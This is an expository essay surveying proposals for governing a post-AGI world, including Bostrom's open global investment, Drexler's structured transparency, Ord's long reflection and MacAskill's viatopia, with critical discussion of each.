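The main task in the constructive approach is to invent new economic and political institutions that serve people even when nobody needs their work. Its supporters agree that a catastrophe would be terrible, but they doubt that anyone can work out what to build from a list of disasters. They also think some of the best chances to build these institutions will disappear once somebody holds the wealth and power that advanced AI could bring.

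### Why avoiding catastrophe gives too little guidance

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes the basic complaint, which is that "not catastrophe" covers so many different futures that nobody can navigate by it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a choice that illustrates the problem. Suppose that some AI systems come to have minds much like ours, and that a democracy gives them the vote. Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, and the copies might all vote the same way. The country would then have three options:

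- deny equal votes to beings that may deserve them as much as any human does;
- restrict who may create new minds;
- let whoever can afford the most copies win elections.

Someone who only wants to prevent catastrophe has a good reason to reject the last option, because it could give the rich permanent control of the government. Choosing between the other two requires an opinion about what voting is for. The design of the voting rules can also make the choice less painful. For example, Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule that would split one vote between a person and any copies of them, so that nobody could gain influence by copying themselves.

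William MacAskill warns in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that without a positive vision, the world may end up with whatever markets and geopolitical rivalry produce. For instance, a country that protected digital workers from mistreatment could lose business to countries that did not, and the protection might disappear everywhere even if most people supported it.

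However, the default is not always bad. Markets respond to what people want, and a poor plan can do more harm than no plan. The argument is strongest for those who have no money or votes to influence the default, such as people not yet born.

### Sharing a much larger prize

A shared goal could also help rivals cooperate. Dafoe thinks a realistic and appealing model of AI governance could guide countries out of a race, since it would be foolish to risk a vast common gain by fighting over shares of it. His unexplained footnote, "Paretotopia?", refers to an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In a Paretotopia, AI expands the world's resources so much that nearly everyone can gain enormously, and conflict isn't worth the risk.

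An invented example shows why growth could have this effect. Two rivals each own half of the world's wealth, and each gains one point of value from every tenfold increase in its own wealth. Either can share peacefully or start a conflict. A rival that starts a conflict ends up with 90 per cent of everything if it wins, but keeps only a tenth of its current wealth if it loses.

- **Without growth**, sharing is worth nothing extra, winning is worth 0.26 points and losing costs 1 point. Starting a conflict makes sense if the chance of losing is below about 20 per cent.
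- **If the economy grows a thousandfold**, sharing is worth 3 points, winning is worth 3.26 and losing still costs 1. Starting a conflict now makes sense only if the chance of losing is below about 6 per cent.

The extra reward for winning is the same 0.26 points in both cases, but the loser of a conflict in a growing economy also misses the growth.

This reasoning works only for people who care less about each additional gain as they get richer. It does not apply to status, because not everyone can move up a ranking at once. It may not apply to military power either, since a country with half of a huge economy could still fear a rival with the other half. Both sides also have to believe in the growth before it arrives, which is why Dafoe wanted someone to find a simple and evocative way to describe it.

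Uncertainty about who will win is another reason to cooperate early. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that with advanced AI some of this ignorance is real, because nobody is sure who will build it first. Most people value a second fortune less than a first, so they would benefit from an agreement that works like insurance, in which the winner shares the gains with everyone else. Most people have a similar attitude to power, and would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's.

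The insurance could also be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, output per person doubles roughly every 35 years, so the calculation depends on AI making growth much faster.

This argument has two difficulties. Bostrom and colleagues conceded in 2018 that some places were less likely than others to produce advanced AI, and a country that expects to win has less reason to insure itself against losing. The winner also has to keep its promise after it knows it has won, when it has the most to gain from breaking it. Uncertainty about who will win may persuade people to sign early, but the agreement needs another way to make the winner comply.

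### From a goal to a first step

Constructive work can proceed in four steps:

1. State what an arrangement must achieve.
2. Choose institutions that could achieve it.
3. Test whether powerful parties would join and keep to it.
4. Reason backwards from the finished arrangement to what people can do now.

Dafoe's pages on ideal governance discuss the first three steps and raise the fourth as a problem of "sequencing", but these steps are not an official procedure.

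The immediate difficulty is that people want different things. Bostrom and colleagues try to get around this with a "vector field" approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, like a weather map that shows the wind at each place. Here the points are political views, and the arrows show how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policies that each view supports. Someone who currently gives economic equality an importance of X should give it an importance of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(X) in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would create. The function *f* might add something to X, or it might change which kinds of equality matter. The approach is useful only if the arrows show a pattern, because if every ideology needed its own unrelated adjustment, *f* would just be a list of those adjustments.

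Even slight generosity can make a large difference when a state is rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. In their example, a government cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat and slightly about the welfare of animals. It allows factory farming while the country is poor. If the country becomes rich enough, even this slight concern is sufficient reason to discourage factory farming, but a government with no concern for animals would never do so. Similarly, an extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income, so whether it gives anything matters much more than whether it gives 0.1 or 10 per cent.

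They derive a list of such aims, or *desiderata*, under four headings:

| Heading | What a good arrangement would provide |
|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Rapid progress towards safe superintelligence; reliable safety techniques; drastic measures to stabilise the world if a catastrophe would otherwise follow; as little chaos as possible |
| **Allocation** | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little for causes that are cheap to satisfy and that few people oppose; no unnecessary upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
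| **Population** | No mistreatment of digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new ones |
| **Process** | Willingness to think from first principles; wisdom; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

The demand that everyone should benefit from superintelligence follows from fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so she should also receive a share of the gains.

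The list is not entirely neutral, since someone who thinks humanity should never build superintelligence will not want rapid progress towards it. The arrows also show only a direction, so they give no way to decide how much safety to give up for speed when the two conflict. Still, the method gives people who disagree about politics something specific to discuss, and several of the aims, such as universal benefit, would be hard to derive from a list of catastrophes.

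Dafoe asks who should have the right to make which decisions, under what voting rules, and who should receive what information. The institutions have to protect people from two opposite dangers, totalitarian takeover and tyranny of the majority. Countries already have partial remedies for both, including fair elections, independent courts, federalism and constitutional rights. Dafoe therefore recommends recruiting political scientists who study constitutions, so that AI researchers don't have to work out the principles of good government from scratch.

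The next step is to test whether states would cooperate. Dafoe suggests that they are more likely to do so when:

- they all see a strong interest in an agreement;
- they trust one another in other matters;
- they agree on what compliance means;
- they can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
- they would not suffer much if another state cheated;
- they have little to gain from cheating themselves.

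He thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four. It could do better on the first if governments came to see racing as an existential danger and cooperation as enormously beneficial. An arrangement that fails the test may still be workable, because each failure shows where work is needed. For example, if inspectors cannot verify a limit on AI training, engineers can try to develop a way to verify it.

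### Working backwards from an imagined future

Before people can reason backwards from a good future, they have to describe it in some detail. *Worldbuilding*, a technique borrowed from fiction, means inventing a world thoroughly enough that its parts have to fit together. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. They wrote a timeline of the years up to then, short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions such as how people had kept AGI safe.

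The creators of eight of these worlds later discussed them on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine A World*. In one world, people develop AGI but keep it out of practical use, while narrower AI systems transform everything else. Medicine and therapy improve, but inequality remains and society splits into media bubbles whose members cannot agree about reality. Readers of a story this detailed have to decide whether they would accept the trade-off, which a slogan about beneficial AI would hide.

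The contest required entrants to explain how AGI stayed safe, but its rules guaranteed that outcome and excluded major wars and other global catastrophes. This weakened the contest as a planning exercise, because a timeline could cover the most dangerous years without showing that its solutions would have worked.

*Backcasting* starts from a described future and reasons backwards to the decisions that would lead to it, whereas forecasting estimates what is likely to happen. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, tried the technique at a workshop on how openly developers should share AI models, data and code. Seventy-five people registered, of whom 41 worked in academia, 15 in civil society, 11 in industry, 7 in government and 1 at a foundation.

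After a day of talks, the participants worked in groups of seven to nine. The groups stayed the same through three sessions:

1. They imagined the world they wanted to live in ten years later, the values that would define it and the role of AI in it.
2. They turned these visions into actions.
3. They listed what researchers would need to find out.

Participants wanted many of the same things, including shared prosperity, stronger communities, democratic control of AI, control over their own data and a healthy environment. They disagreed much more about what to do. One proposal was a "safe harbor" to protect developers of open models from legal liability, while another would make developers liable for foreseeable harms. One group wrote that openness should be compulsory, but also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities.

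Smith and colleagues identified four tensions. People differed on whether openness is valuable in itself or only as a means to other things. They differed on whether to release more models or help more people use existing ones, and on whether openness should be compulsory or conditional. Finally, some thought openness alone would redistribute power, while others thought this depended on who builds, governs and uses the open systems.

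The study does not quite show that people agree on goals and disagree only about methods. The groups produced different visions, and the common themes emerged when the researchers combined them. People who want incompatible things can also endorse words as broad as "justice" and "agency". The disagreement about actions is hard to interpret too, because the organisers deliberately did not seek consensus and nobody knows how much of it the participants could have resolved. Most participants were based in the United States.

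The exercise also did not produce a complete backcast. It listed many actions under eight subjects, such as funding and infrastructure, but did not put them in order, so a government using the list would still have to work out who should act first and which measures depend on others. Even so, the workshop revealed conflicts before anyone had written a law, and a statement of shared values would have hidden them.

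### Who should build AGI?

The four steps are harder to carry out when the problem is a race between powerful developers. Dafoe's four models of an international institution, which range from a standards agency to a world monopoly on AI development, are all meant to restrain the race from outside. He thought the standards agency was almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing. The stronger models would do more to stop a race, but they would require powerful states to give up more. The 1946 plan to put nuclear materials under an international authority failed, and Dafoe recommends studying why.

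Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes instead that companies develop AGI and open their ownership to investors worldwide. In his most detailed example, a publicly traded American company, "AGI Corp", leads AGI development. Anyone may buy shares, including the governments and citizens of rival countries, up to a high limit such as 20 per cent for any one country. The US government can still regulate the company, or even stop it from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards, but promises not to nationalise it, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

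Bostrom calls the arrangement open global investment, or OGI. In another version, several companies compete under similar rules. He gives three main reasons for the proposal:

- Property rights and company law already exist, and people have tested them for much longer than any institution that governments might invent for AGI.
- Shareholders in many countries, especially rich and influential ones, would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Rivals would also lose less if the company won, so they might take fewer risks to beat it.
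- Governments could adopt the model quickly, because it resembles what already happens. In a preface to a later version, Bostrom called it "basically the status quo", and added that he was not proposing it with very high conviction.

Bostrom also argues that OGI would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Even if they all had equal stakes in a national project, the other 95.8 per cent of people would have none, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the figure for global share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92. By this measure, the stock market would spread ownership of AGI more widely than a US government project.

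But the comparison covers ownership better than control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders owned 1 per cent of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everybody else owned one-vote shares, the founders would control 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that ideally both profits and votes should be widespread. Still, founders who want to keep control have good reason to choose a structure like this one, and rivals who fear the company would find dividends a poor substitute for influence over it.

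| Arrangement | Effect on a race | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards agency** | Developers know what counts as safe, but can still race | Nobody has to comply |
| **Inspection agency** | Cheating becomes riskier | States have to admit inspectors and then punish violators |
| **Enforcement agency** | Cheating becomes very difficult | Great powers have to accept an authority that can overrule them |
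| **International developer** | The race ends if the monopoly holds | Great powers have to give up a strategic technology |
| **Open global investment** | Losing hurts less, so rivals may hurry less | The host government may restrict the company's sales or seize it |

Bostrom acknowledges that under OGI, rivals such as China would probably keep their own projects even if they owned shares and trusted the United States to respect their ownership, because Washington could still forbid the company to sell them its best systems. He expects OGI to have only a marginal effect on the race, unless it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

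The United States' promise not to seize the company is also fragile. An AGI company would be a tempting political target if it earned huge profits while people blamed it for mass unemployment. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval, so that, for example, two-thirds of them together could shut the company down if the United States broke its promise. This might reassure foreign investors, but it is hard to imagine an American president allowing other governments to switch off the country's most important industry.

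Another conflict would arise if AI improved very quickly. Officials could not write regulations fast enough, and Bostrom thinks they might need to work inside the company or oversee it continuously. But closer involvement would make it easier for the government to take over the company, and he acknowledges that investors would then need extra protection.

Other writers prefer public ownership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a project run by a group of countries. Such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to achieve a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with dangers. The drawbacks could include concentrated power, slower innovation and bureaucracy. One precedent for joint ownership is Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network and gave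 its members votes broadly in proportion to their investment. Bostrom replies that an international project would not stop anyone else from competing. The Soviet Union and its allies, for example, built their own network in response to Intelsat.

Much of this disagreement is about which arrangements governments would accept. Bostrom compares OGI with alternatives he considers realistic, and he thinks a joint project including both the United States and China is quite unlikely. The case for OGI would weaken if such a project became more likely, although he suggests that rivals willing to abandon their own projects for a joint one might also do so for an American company in which they held shares.

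Only one of Dafoe's models, the international developer, is an alternative to OGI. The others use standards, inspections or enforcement to control what developers may do, whereas OGI determines who owns them. Bostrom says OGI is compatible with international bodies that set standards, monitor compliance or enforce rules. Since shareholding alone would probably not slow a race much, combining OGI with inspections looks more promising than relying on either.

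### Security without universal surveillance

Inspections raise the conflict between security and autonomy, which Dafoe considers central to ideal governance. Bostrom describes its most extreme form, a choice between devastation and a surveillance system that a tyrant could use.

Drexler's proposed way out is *structured transparency*, which means controlling exactly who can learn what, and for which purpose. Airport dogs provide a simple example. A dog trained to find explosives can alert the police to a bomb in a suitcase but cannot reveal what is in the owner's diary. An officer who opens the suitcase may find out both. Software could offer the same kind of selective inspection for many other questions. An inspection of a data centre might work like this:

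1. The parties agree on a narrow question, such as whether anyone has trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power.
2. An automated inspector examines the records inside the data centre. Encryption or sealed equipment prevents it from sending them elsewhere.
3. The inspector releases only the answer.
4. Both sides can examine the inspector and test it on cases where they already know the answer, so that neither can secretly rig it.

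Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on ways for inspectors to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. Similar methods could help with AI, where competing developers may become more reckless if they learn exactly how far their rivals have got. An inspection agency could confirm that every developer was respecting a limit without revealing much else.

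The method works less well when the danger could come from anybody. Suppose an automated system detected all 8,000 would-be attackers in Bostrom's example and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. In a world of eight billion people, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, who would make up about 99 per cent of its suspects. Officials would need to look more closely at each suspect, who would then lose the privacy the system was supposed to protect. That is still much better than watching everybody all the time.

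Who controls the question is a greater problem. A government that can use every phone to check whether its owner is making a biological weapon can also check whether the owner is organising a strike. Retraining thousands of dogs would take a long time and attract attention, but an official could change software overnight. Designers could require several independent bodies to approve any new question, much as Bostrom would divide the keys to a data centre among several countries. Citizens would then depend on those bodies staying independent.

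Structured transparency therefore comes close to removing the dilemma when a danger leaves clear signs in a few places, such as large data centres or companies that make DNA. When the danger is hidden in the everyday behaviour of billions of people, the proposal mostly shifts the dilemma from limiting what the watchers can see to controlling who can change their instructions. That may still be an advantage, because people who write constitutions have more experience with dividing authority than with limiting what a camera records.

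### Five kinds of good future

Arrangements such as OGI and structured transparency are parts of a future, and people disagree about what that future should look like as a whole. The five clusters in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* cover much of that disagreement. The post presents the clusters as ingredients that people could combine.

| Cluster | What people hope for | What would have to be true |
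|---|---|---|
| **Abundance aligns incentives** | AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so easy, that cooperation pays better than conflict | Nobody gains overwhelming power first; defence is cheaper than attack; people care more about what they have than about outranking others |
| **Liberal pluralism** | Groups follow their own ideas of a good life, and everyone can leave | Exit rights hold even against far more capable AI; people agree on the basic rules; there is somewhere to go |
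| **Waypoint futures** | Humanity keeps its options open until it understands more | Learning more is worth the delay; reflection makes progress; the institutions that protect options do not become permanent themselves |
| **Cosmic bargains** | Humans accept a limited part of the universe and leave the rest to their AI successors, in return for survival | AI has a reason to offer the deal and to keep it; the human part is large enough |
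| **Preference extrapolation** | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly | AI can do this without distorting the result; people's wishes converge or they can compromise |

The first cluster includes Drexler's Paretotopia, to which the post adds an objection. Abundance might make conflict pointless, but the prospect of abundance could first set off a "last scramble" for the best position. Bargaining would not correct an unfair result, because people can trade efficiently from a very unfair starting point.

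A more basic problem with a bargain with superintelligent AI is that humans have no reason to trust the AI's promise unless they can tell what it intends. If they could tell, they could probably build a system that shares their values and would not need the bargain. Some versions try to avoid this problem by assuming that the AI would keep its word to protect its reputation with other powerful beings, which is much more speculative.

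Preference extrapolation has a centralised form, in which one process tries to work out what humanity as a whole would want, and a decentralised form, in which personal AI systems represent individuals and negotiate with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the centralised form. He wanted it to act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and he included a "Last Judge" who could veto the outcome. The decentralised form gives less power to a single system, but it cannot catch a moral mistake that everyone shares. People cannot easily check in either form whether AI has discovered their deeper wishes or replaced them.

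The post also separates visions that describe a *destination* from those that describe a *generator*, a process expected to produce good results. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what, while liberal pluralism is a generator because it sets rules under which people keep making their own choices. A process is safer if nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, since it leaves room to correct mistakes. But a rule that nobody may impose their values on everyone else needs strong protection, which could make the rule itself permanent. One partial answer is to make such rules difficult but not impossible to change, as many constitutions do.

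Many disagreements about which future to aim for stem from disagreements about dangers. People who mainly fear that individuals will misuse AI tend to accept more central control, while those who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship want power spread more widely. These preferences also depend on whether people believe that attack will be easier than defence, and that there are moral truths a sufficiently intelligent system could discover. Even someone committed to the constructive approach therefore needs much of what diagnostic research provides.

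The post draws mostly on writers from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and it leaves out visions in which AI replaces humanity. Religious and non-Western traditions might add clusters or change the assumptions. The post's most important criticism, that most of the visions have no *theory of transition*, would probably still hold. These visions don't explain how to get from the present to the future they describe, and they skip the period in which AI is improving quickly, institutions are incomplete and power is available to whoever takes it.

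Proposals such as OGI tend to have the opposite gap. Bostrom describes how companies and governments could behave in the next few years, but he finds it very hard to imagine good governance for a fully post-AGI world, and hopes that superintelligent advisers will help. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* describes the best existing plan, with some exasperation, as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". OGI is a much more careful plan, but it also depends on AI advice and on property rights holding.

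One practical suggestion in the post is to speed up the development of tools that help people forecast, negotiate and verify agreements, because almost every vision of the future needs them. They could make the transition safer even while people disagree about where it should lead. But they would not be enough for those who want to postpone permanent decisions until humanity has had time to reflect. Making the world safe enough for a long period of reflection may first require permanent decisions on the questions they want time to consider, such as global government, space settlement and the use of AI.

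## Positions between a blueprint and pure risk prevention

Describing a good future is difficult largely because people try to settle its final form. Three positions leave that form open without limiting governance to preventing catastrophes. *Piecemeal engineering* means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes making humanity safe first, then taking as long as necessary to decide what to aim for. William MacAskill's *viatopia* is a state of society from which people are likely to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

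### Piecemeal engineering and protopia

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) largely to explain the origins of totalitarianism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In its ninth chapter, he contrasts utopian engineers, who design an ideal society and then reorganise everything to fit it, with piecemeal engineers, who look for the greatest and most urgent evils and change single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or the courts, one at a time. Piecemeal engineers may privately hope for an ideal society, but their method doesn't depend on it.

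Popper's case is mainly about learning. Every reform has effects that nobody intended, so reformers need a way to notice them. Suppose a government lets AI systems decide claims for disability benefits in one region. It can compare the number of errors there with that elsewhere, listen to people whose claims the system wrongly refused, and bring back human officials if the results are bad. If it instead replaced its welfare system, courts and tax offices in the same year, nobody could tell which change had made people poorer. Its leaders would have staked so much on the plan that they might silence anyone who complained. Popper also feared that supporters of rival ideals would end up fighting.

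China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* describes the alternative as a politics of continual adjustment in response to what people want. Authoritarians of the left and right, by contrast, expect to reach a destination where discussion and compromise are no longer needed. Piecemeal reform also suits governments with little money. In considering how it could work in Nigeria, Ezeugwu (2020) lists among its advantages that a government can use its existing resources for people's most urgent needs. The reforms can also be ambitious. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper counted even constitutional reform as piecemeal, as long as people could compare the results with what they had expected.

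Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, reached a similar position by thinking about technology. In *Protopia*, a post on his blog The Technium, he writes that he has never found a utopia he would want to live in. He does not expect lawless dystopias to last, because the biggest bandits soon suppress the smaller ones and turn into a corrupt government. He expects *protopia*, a state that is slightly better today than it was yesterday, although it brings as many new problems as benefits. Kelly told Big Think that nobody would notice a 1 per cent improvement in the world, but that the effect would be obvious if it happened every year. At that rate, the world would be twice as good after about 70 years.

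MacAskill attributes to both Popper and Kelly the view that people should not act on any big picture of where society is going. This is not quite fair to Kelly, who hoped that people would start imagining plausible and desirable futures again, and that modest ones might be "thrilling enough to aim towards".

MacAskill compares piecemeal reform to a hill-climbing algorithm, which only takes small steps upwards. It can get stuck at the top of a low hill, because the route to a higher one starts by going down. He also expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and thinks piecemeal reformers have no way to decide which should come first. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours in February 2026, replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that would be an urgent problem too. MacAskill answered that a possible disaster is harder to evaluate than deaths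 already happening, and that protopianism offers no grounds for calling either much more important.

Popper tells reformers to begin with the greatest and most urgent evils, which gives them a way to rank problems. The more serious difficulty is that his method depends on feedback. A government can count the people wrongly denied benefits, but it cannot observe that a policy has reduced the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. If the dictatorship arrives, it will be too late to adjust the policy. Even with ordinary reforms, feedback can come too late. If a trial takes two years and developers replace their models every few months, the results will describe a system that is no longer in use.

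### Existential security and the long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches *existential security*, meaning that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and will stay low. It then goes through a *long reflection* on what kind of future would be best. It tries to create that future only after this reflection.

A society that wants to think for a very long time has to keep the risk extremely low, because small risks add up. If the risk were 1 per cent per century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. At 0.1 per cent per century, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

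*What is the "long reflection"?*, an article from the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Ord and MacAskill want humanity to wait because people, once safe, might rush into an ambitious and possibly irreversible project to arrange the universe's resources according to their current values. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave the example of attempting to spread to the stars, in a passage reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). People could still raise children, make films and cure diseases in the meantime, and would only have to postpone decisions that later generations could not undo.

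The estimated length of the long reflection has fallen sharply. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that ten billion people might debate for 10,000 years. By 2026 he thought superintelligence could do so much thinking that the process might not last very long. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) reports that people in the field now take seriously the idea that it could last only weeks or months, and argues that they are confusing learning with becoming.

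Learning means gaining more accurate beliefs. AI can make this much faster, and people who cannot follow every argument can defer to systems that have repeatedly been right. Becoming means changing what one values. Suppose an AI simulates a wiser version of someone and reports that, after enough reflection, they would care most about maximising a certain crystalline structure. The real person still won't care about crystals, because they haven't had the experiences that changed the simulated version's mind. Torges concludes that a reflection could take only months if people handed nearly all of it to AI. They would then give control of the future to versions of themselves whose values they might find alien.

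This conclusion would not follow if some moral truths overwhelmingly motivated anyone who grasped them, because learning would then be enough. Torges considers this a narrow exception. But his argument allows a compromise in which AI quickly settles the factual questions and people spend decades on the rest.

Critics doubt that a long reflection could last nearly as long as originally proposed. The economist Robin Hanson points out that many small choices often move in the same direction, and that the result can be extremely hard to reverse after a few decades. In excerpts posted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (Schubert, 2021), he argues that preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

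A supporter of the reflection could reply that only a few decisions, such as who may claim other star systems, need to wait, while economies and cultures keep changing. But this approach would allow the slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. The reflection might then end with nobody able to act on its conclusions.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could eliminate the main risks before making any momentous decisions. Stocker also suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to work on and could do badly without them. This second objection is weaker if ordinary life continues during the reflection, as it presumably would.

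In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) questions the assumption that people mainly need more time to think. Dai argues that humans are themselves unsafe and cannot safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. On this view, a pause in AI development would achieve little unless people used it to correct their own faults, so Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction".

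### What viatopia means

MacAskill now regards the long reflection as one example of a broader category he calls viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026), he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

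A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of being guaranteed a *best feasible outcome*. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 points. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 points, and otherwise zero, has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. A society certain to get 45 points does not qualify, even though it faces no risk of disaster. A society with equal chances of the best feasible outcome and extinction scores exactly 50 and so qualifies, which is strange for an idea meant to include safety. MacAskill offers another version for people who don't think value can be measured this way. It requires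 a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one, which would exclude the gamble on extinction.

An "outcome" here is the whole history of a society, so how people reach a result can count as well as the result itself. For example, someone could hold that no future is near-best if a dictator seized power to create it. This also helps answer a reader of Forethought's newsletter who asked whether society should keep its options open forever rather than eventually settle on one grand vision. The definition allows society to keep them open, provided that a history of constant revision could itself be excellent.

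To work out what a viatopia might contain, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who used the term *primary goods* for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests five equivalents for a whole society:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
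- the ability to benefit from trade;
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

These goods would also help people pursue terrible aims. A rich, peaceful and technologically advanced tyranny could have all five. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help society choose well. Society should keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, organise debates so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. He describes the whole list as provisional.

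In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill asked how widely a society should distribute power, whether AI systems and future generations should have any, when it should make its most important decisions, and whether it should make them by voting, through markets or in some other way. He stressed that these questions matter more than his answers, which change. Wiblin compared settling these questions to a constitutional convention, whose members agree on procedures because they cannot agree on every law. MacAskill liked the comparison. The American constitution made some rules hard to change, but it left far more room for experiment than a constitution that gave a single family absolute power.

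MacAskill's most definite view is that power should be widely distributed. Some people who worry about existential risk would rather have one powerful authority guide the world through the dangerous period, because fewer actors could then cause a disaster. MacAskill thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, even after reflection. He adds that people who fight their way to supreme power tend to have frightening personalities and stop hearing criticism that might improve their judgement.

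MacAskill sees three ways in which a society could reach a near-best future:

- It might be easy, because removing obvious evils such as poverty and dictatorship would be enough. In that case, people would probably reach viatopia without aiming for it.
- Most people with power might converge on the right moral view and act on it. MacAskill doubts this, partly because people often accept an argument for giving to charity and then give nothing.
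- A minority with good values might trade with everyone else. He finds this the most promising.

If one group cared mainly about Earth and another wanted to create as many happy lives as possible in distant star systems, they could divide the universe so that each got nearly everything it wanted. The gains from trade would be much smaller if both groups wanted as many happy lives as possible but disagreed about what happiness was. MacAskill worries most about extortion. If people will pay to close factory farms, somebody could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable to collect the money. He thinks that designing a system that rewards honest trade without rewarding such threats is an unsolved problem.

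### Faster cures or more time to coordinate

MacAskill uses a hard decision to distinguish viatopia from rival approaches. Governments could speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow it down to gain time for wisdom, security and coordination.

Delaying advanced AI would have a real downside. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a year's delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. The world population is a little over eight billion, so the delay would save as many people alive today, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve that, and the answer depends on how people used the time.

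MacAskill suspects that a piecemeal reformer would favour developing AI quickly, because disease is a clear evil and AI offers a way to remove it. But the reformer could also support faster approval of AI-designed drugs and more money for hospital trials, while restricting the development of more powerful general models. Each measure would address a specific problem and be reversible. This is probably the best advice available if existing or specialised systems can deliver most of the cures, but it helps much less if the cures require the general systems that create the danger.

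Ord's sequence puts security first, so someone who follows it would slow AI development if faster development added to existential risk. They would not have to postpone medical advances until the long reflection was over, because curing cancer doesn't determine humanity's long-term future. They might want some kinds of AI sooner, such as systems that detect new pathogens.

MacAskill thinks that someone aiming for viatopia could accept a delay to near-term benefits if it helped humanity avoid being locked into a very bad future. This differs from the simplest protopian advice, but it does not follow from his list alone, which includes abundance, technological capability, coordination and low risk without ranking them. The definition does give a way to choose between options, by how much each adds to the expected value of the future, but applying it requires estimates that nobody has. In practice,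 viatopia mainly changes which evidence people look for. Its supporters would ask whether a delay would leave more people able to influence the future or allow a dictatorship to take the lead.

Some of that evidence is starting to appear. Avi Parrack argued in Forethought's newsletter in October 2026 that the United States could probably slow AI research without losing its real advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power for AI rather than a lead of a few months. If he is right, a slowdown would be less risky for the United States than it appears, but it would still be worthwhile only if governments used the time to reach an agreement.

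The three positions can also work together. In a reply to MacAskill's idea, Charbel Raphael suggests that communities try out their own visions locally, funders keep a "protopia budget" for the most pressing problems, and people everywhere share viatopia as a general direction. Raphael expects the last part to be the hardest, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

### Would markets be enough?

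Perhaps people don't need a new idea of a good society, because the best future could emerge mostly from their choices in markets, without anyone having to define it. Governments would prevent any single company or AI system from dominating, tax activities that harm outsiders, and redistribute some of the gains.

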